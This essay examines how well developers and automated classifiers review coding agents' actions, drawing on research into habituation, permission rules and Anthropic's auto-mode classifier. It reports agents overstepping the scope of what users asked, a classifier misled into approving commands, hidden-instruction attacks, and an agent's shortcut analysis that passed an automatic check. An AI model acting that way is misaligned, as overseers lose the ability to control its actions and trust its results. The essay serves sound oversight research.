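Here b is the share of items the user should reject, c is the share of those the user does reject, and f is the share of acceptable items the user rejects anyway. Assuming for simplicity that f is zero, a 3% rejection rate could come from a perfectly attentive user when 3% of commands are bad, or from a careless user who catches 15% of bad commands when 20% are bad.

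The gap in rejection rates between plans and commands could also arise without any difference in attention. A developer who catches 65% of the faulty ones in each group would reject 39% of plans if 60% were faulty, and about 3% of commands if 5% were. Plans are probably wrong more often, because a plan contains many decisions and the agent makes it when it has the least information about the task. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands.

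Users' settings are better evidence that many people don't want to review each command. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

### Evidence from outside the companies

No independent study has repeated Anthropic's test with developers, but several are relevant to it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reading code carefully seems to be a separate habit from reading approval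 prompts carefully.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved agents' actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so the results show that hasty approval is common but don't measure how many bad commands it lets through.

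In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed people's decisions directly. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, far more than Anthropic's testers caught.

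The tasks differed in ways that should have helped participants, since the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were ones to stop. Approval rates for those actions ranged from 21% for a public post saying that the user was travelling to 88% for an unrequested call to the airport. Some participants probably read about the call and liked the idea, so not every approval in this experiment was a lapse of attention.

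### Why people stop reading

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. It fell much less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

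Weaker brain activity might only mean the brain recognises a familiar picture with less effort. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore also tested behaviour. People's attention to warnings declined over five days of brain scanning and eye tracking, but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps increasingly ignored warnings about what the apps could access, but those whose warnings changed appearance kept heeding them much more often.

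Permission prompts look the same each time except for the command they show. If developers have habituated to that appearance, they may approve before reading the command, and changing the appearance should help. Changing it on every prompt would itself be tiring, so it makes more sense to reserve an unusual appearance for risky commands. Something other than the developer would then have to decide which commands are risky.

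People miss more as a long watch goes on, even when the display doesn't encourage habituation. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, also found that people missed a much larger share of targets when targets hardly ever appeared.

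Anthropic's result could come from any of these. Researchers could tell them apart by giving some testers a prompt that looks different, others a rest, and others more frequent dangerous commands. If none of these changes helped but a plain description of the command's effect did, the main problem would be that testers didn't understand what the command would do.

### Fewer prompts in better places

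If every prompt uses up some attention, asking less often might catch more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first C prompts and then declines:

reliability after ℓ prompts = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer is catching half of the dangerous actions by the 50th prompt. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the 64% that looked riskiest let 42% through. This benefit follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it that way. The model also assumes that fresh reviewers catch more than Anthropic's testers did. The testers refused only 17% early on, so fewer prompts alone could not have raised their rate much above that.

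Yan's experiment gives a further reason for doubt. In one version, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. Participants then blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked when participants reviewed all 18 actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

In another version, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who had decided on each action individually. The approval rate is still 58% if every action blocked by a "never" rule is counted as a refusal. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already done the checking.

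The placement and content of prompts may therefore matter more than their number. Two-thirds of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who inspected the actual code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review.

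Interrupting people also helps to some extent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. About one in four noticed something odd when an alert stopped them at the suspicious output, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who saw a standard notice at the start.

Some users watch the agent work instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments that look unusual, in which case they would miss a dangerous step that looks ordinary.

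### A reviewer that doesn't tire

Automated review removes the person from most decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with written reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program stops and asks the person.

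The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might influence its decisions. In an early evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session of 60 ordinary actions has about a one-in-five chance of at least one wrongly blocked action, if the errors are independent.

The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Agents that applied a remembered permission too broadly made a similar error. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

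Independent tests with vague requests produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of actions outside the user's intended scope went ahead. This was partly because the classifier never reviews file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed something.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same set of tasks with three products. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. When the researchers added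 the rules to the requests, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of out-of-scope actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents themselves received the rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Unlike a person, a classifier checks the hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, but it cannot enforce a limit that is missing from its input. Even when the limit is included, the classifier may approve an action that breaks it. In one set of tests, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Publishing a program without asking could easily be rated the same way.

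Attackers may also try to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded while the classifier was on. The software developer Simon Willison wants independent confirmation of that result, though he accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's own instructions tell it to. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's automated reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped.

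### Planting faults to measure reviewers

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A program should therefore not treat repeated approval as a wish to stop being asked.

Anthropic's test shows how an employer could check whether developers read the prompts. A program would occasionally replace a prompt with a fake dangerous command. If the developer approved it, the program would run nothing and immediately tell them they had approved a fake. Besides measuring attention, this would show developers apparently dangerous commands more often and give them the feedback that routine checks usually lack. Nobody has yet tested whether it keeps developers alert for months, and they might learn to recognise the fakes.

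Judging one person would also take many fakes. Someone who catches 80% of them would typically catch 16 out of 20, but chance alone would often move the result by two either way. At one a week, 20 fakes take nearly five months. Employers could get useful figures sooner for a team, or for two designs of the prompt. Those figures would also be fairer, since nearly everyone in Anthropic's test failed.

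### Why a person in the loop is not enough

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop does little unless that person can oversee the work. They name four requirements: knowing what the agent can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, being able to direct it, and being able to step in before the damage is done. They say companies tend to provide ways to step in, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, but neglect the first two requirements. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent.

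Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on its own research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A permission prompt for running the analysis would have looked routine.

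In another task, a researcher checked an agent's work by plotting the movement of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, so the researcher could see at a glance whether the agent was analysing the right thing. This kind of check takes little effort and tests whether the work serves its purpose. But it could miss labels that had slipped by one video frame, because they would still look plausible.

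The laboratory cases illustrate what a reviewer needs, but Passi and Singh did not measure how much it helps. Their argument about responsibility depends less on that measurement. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A developer who approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones is in that position if about 95% of people would have done the same. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent, and that the companies building agents share responsibility for making the agents' work easy enough to check.
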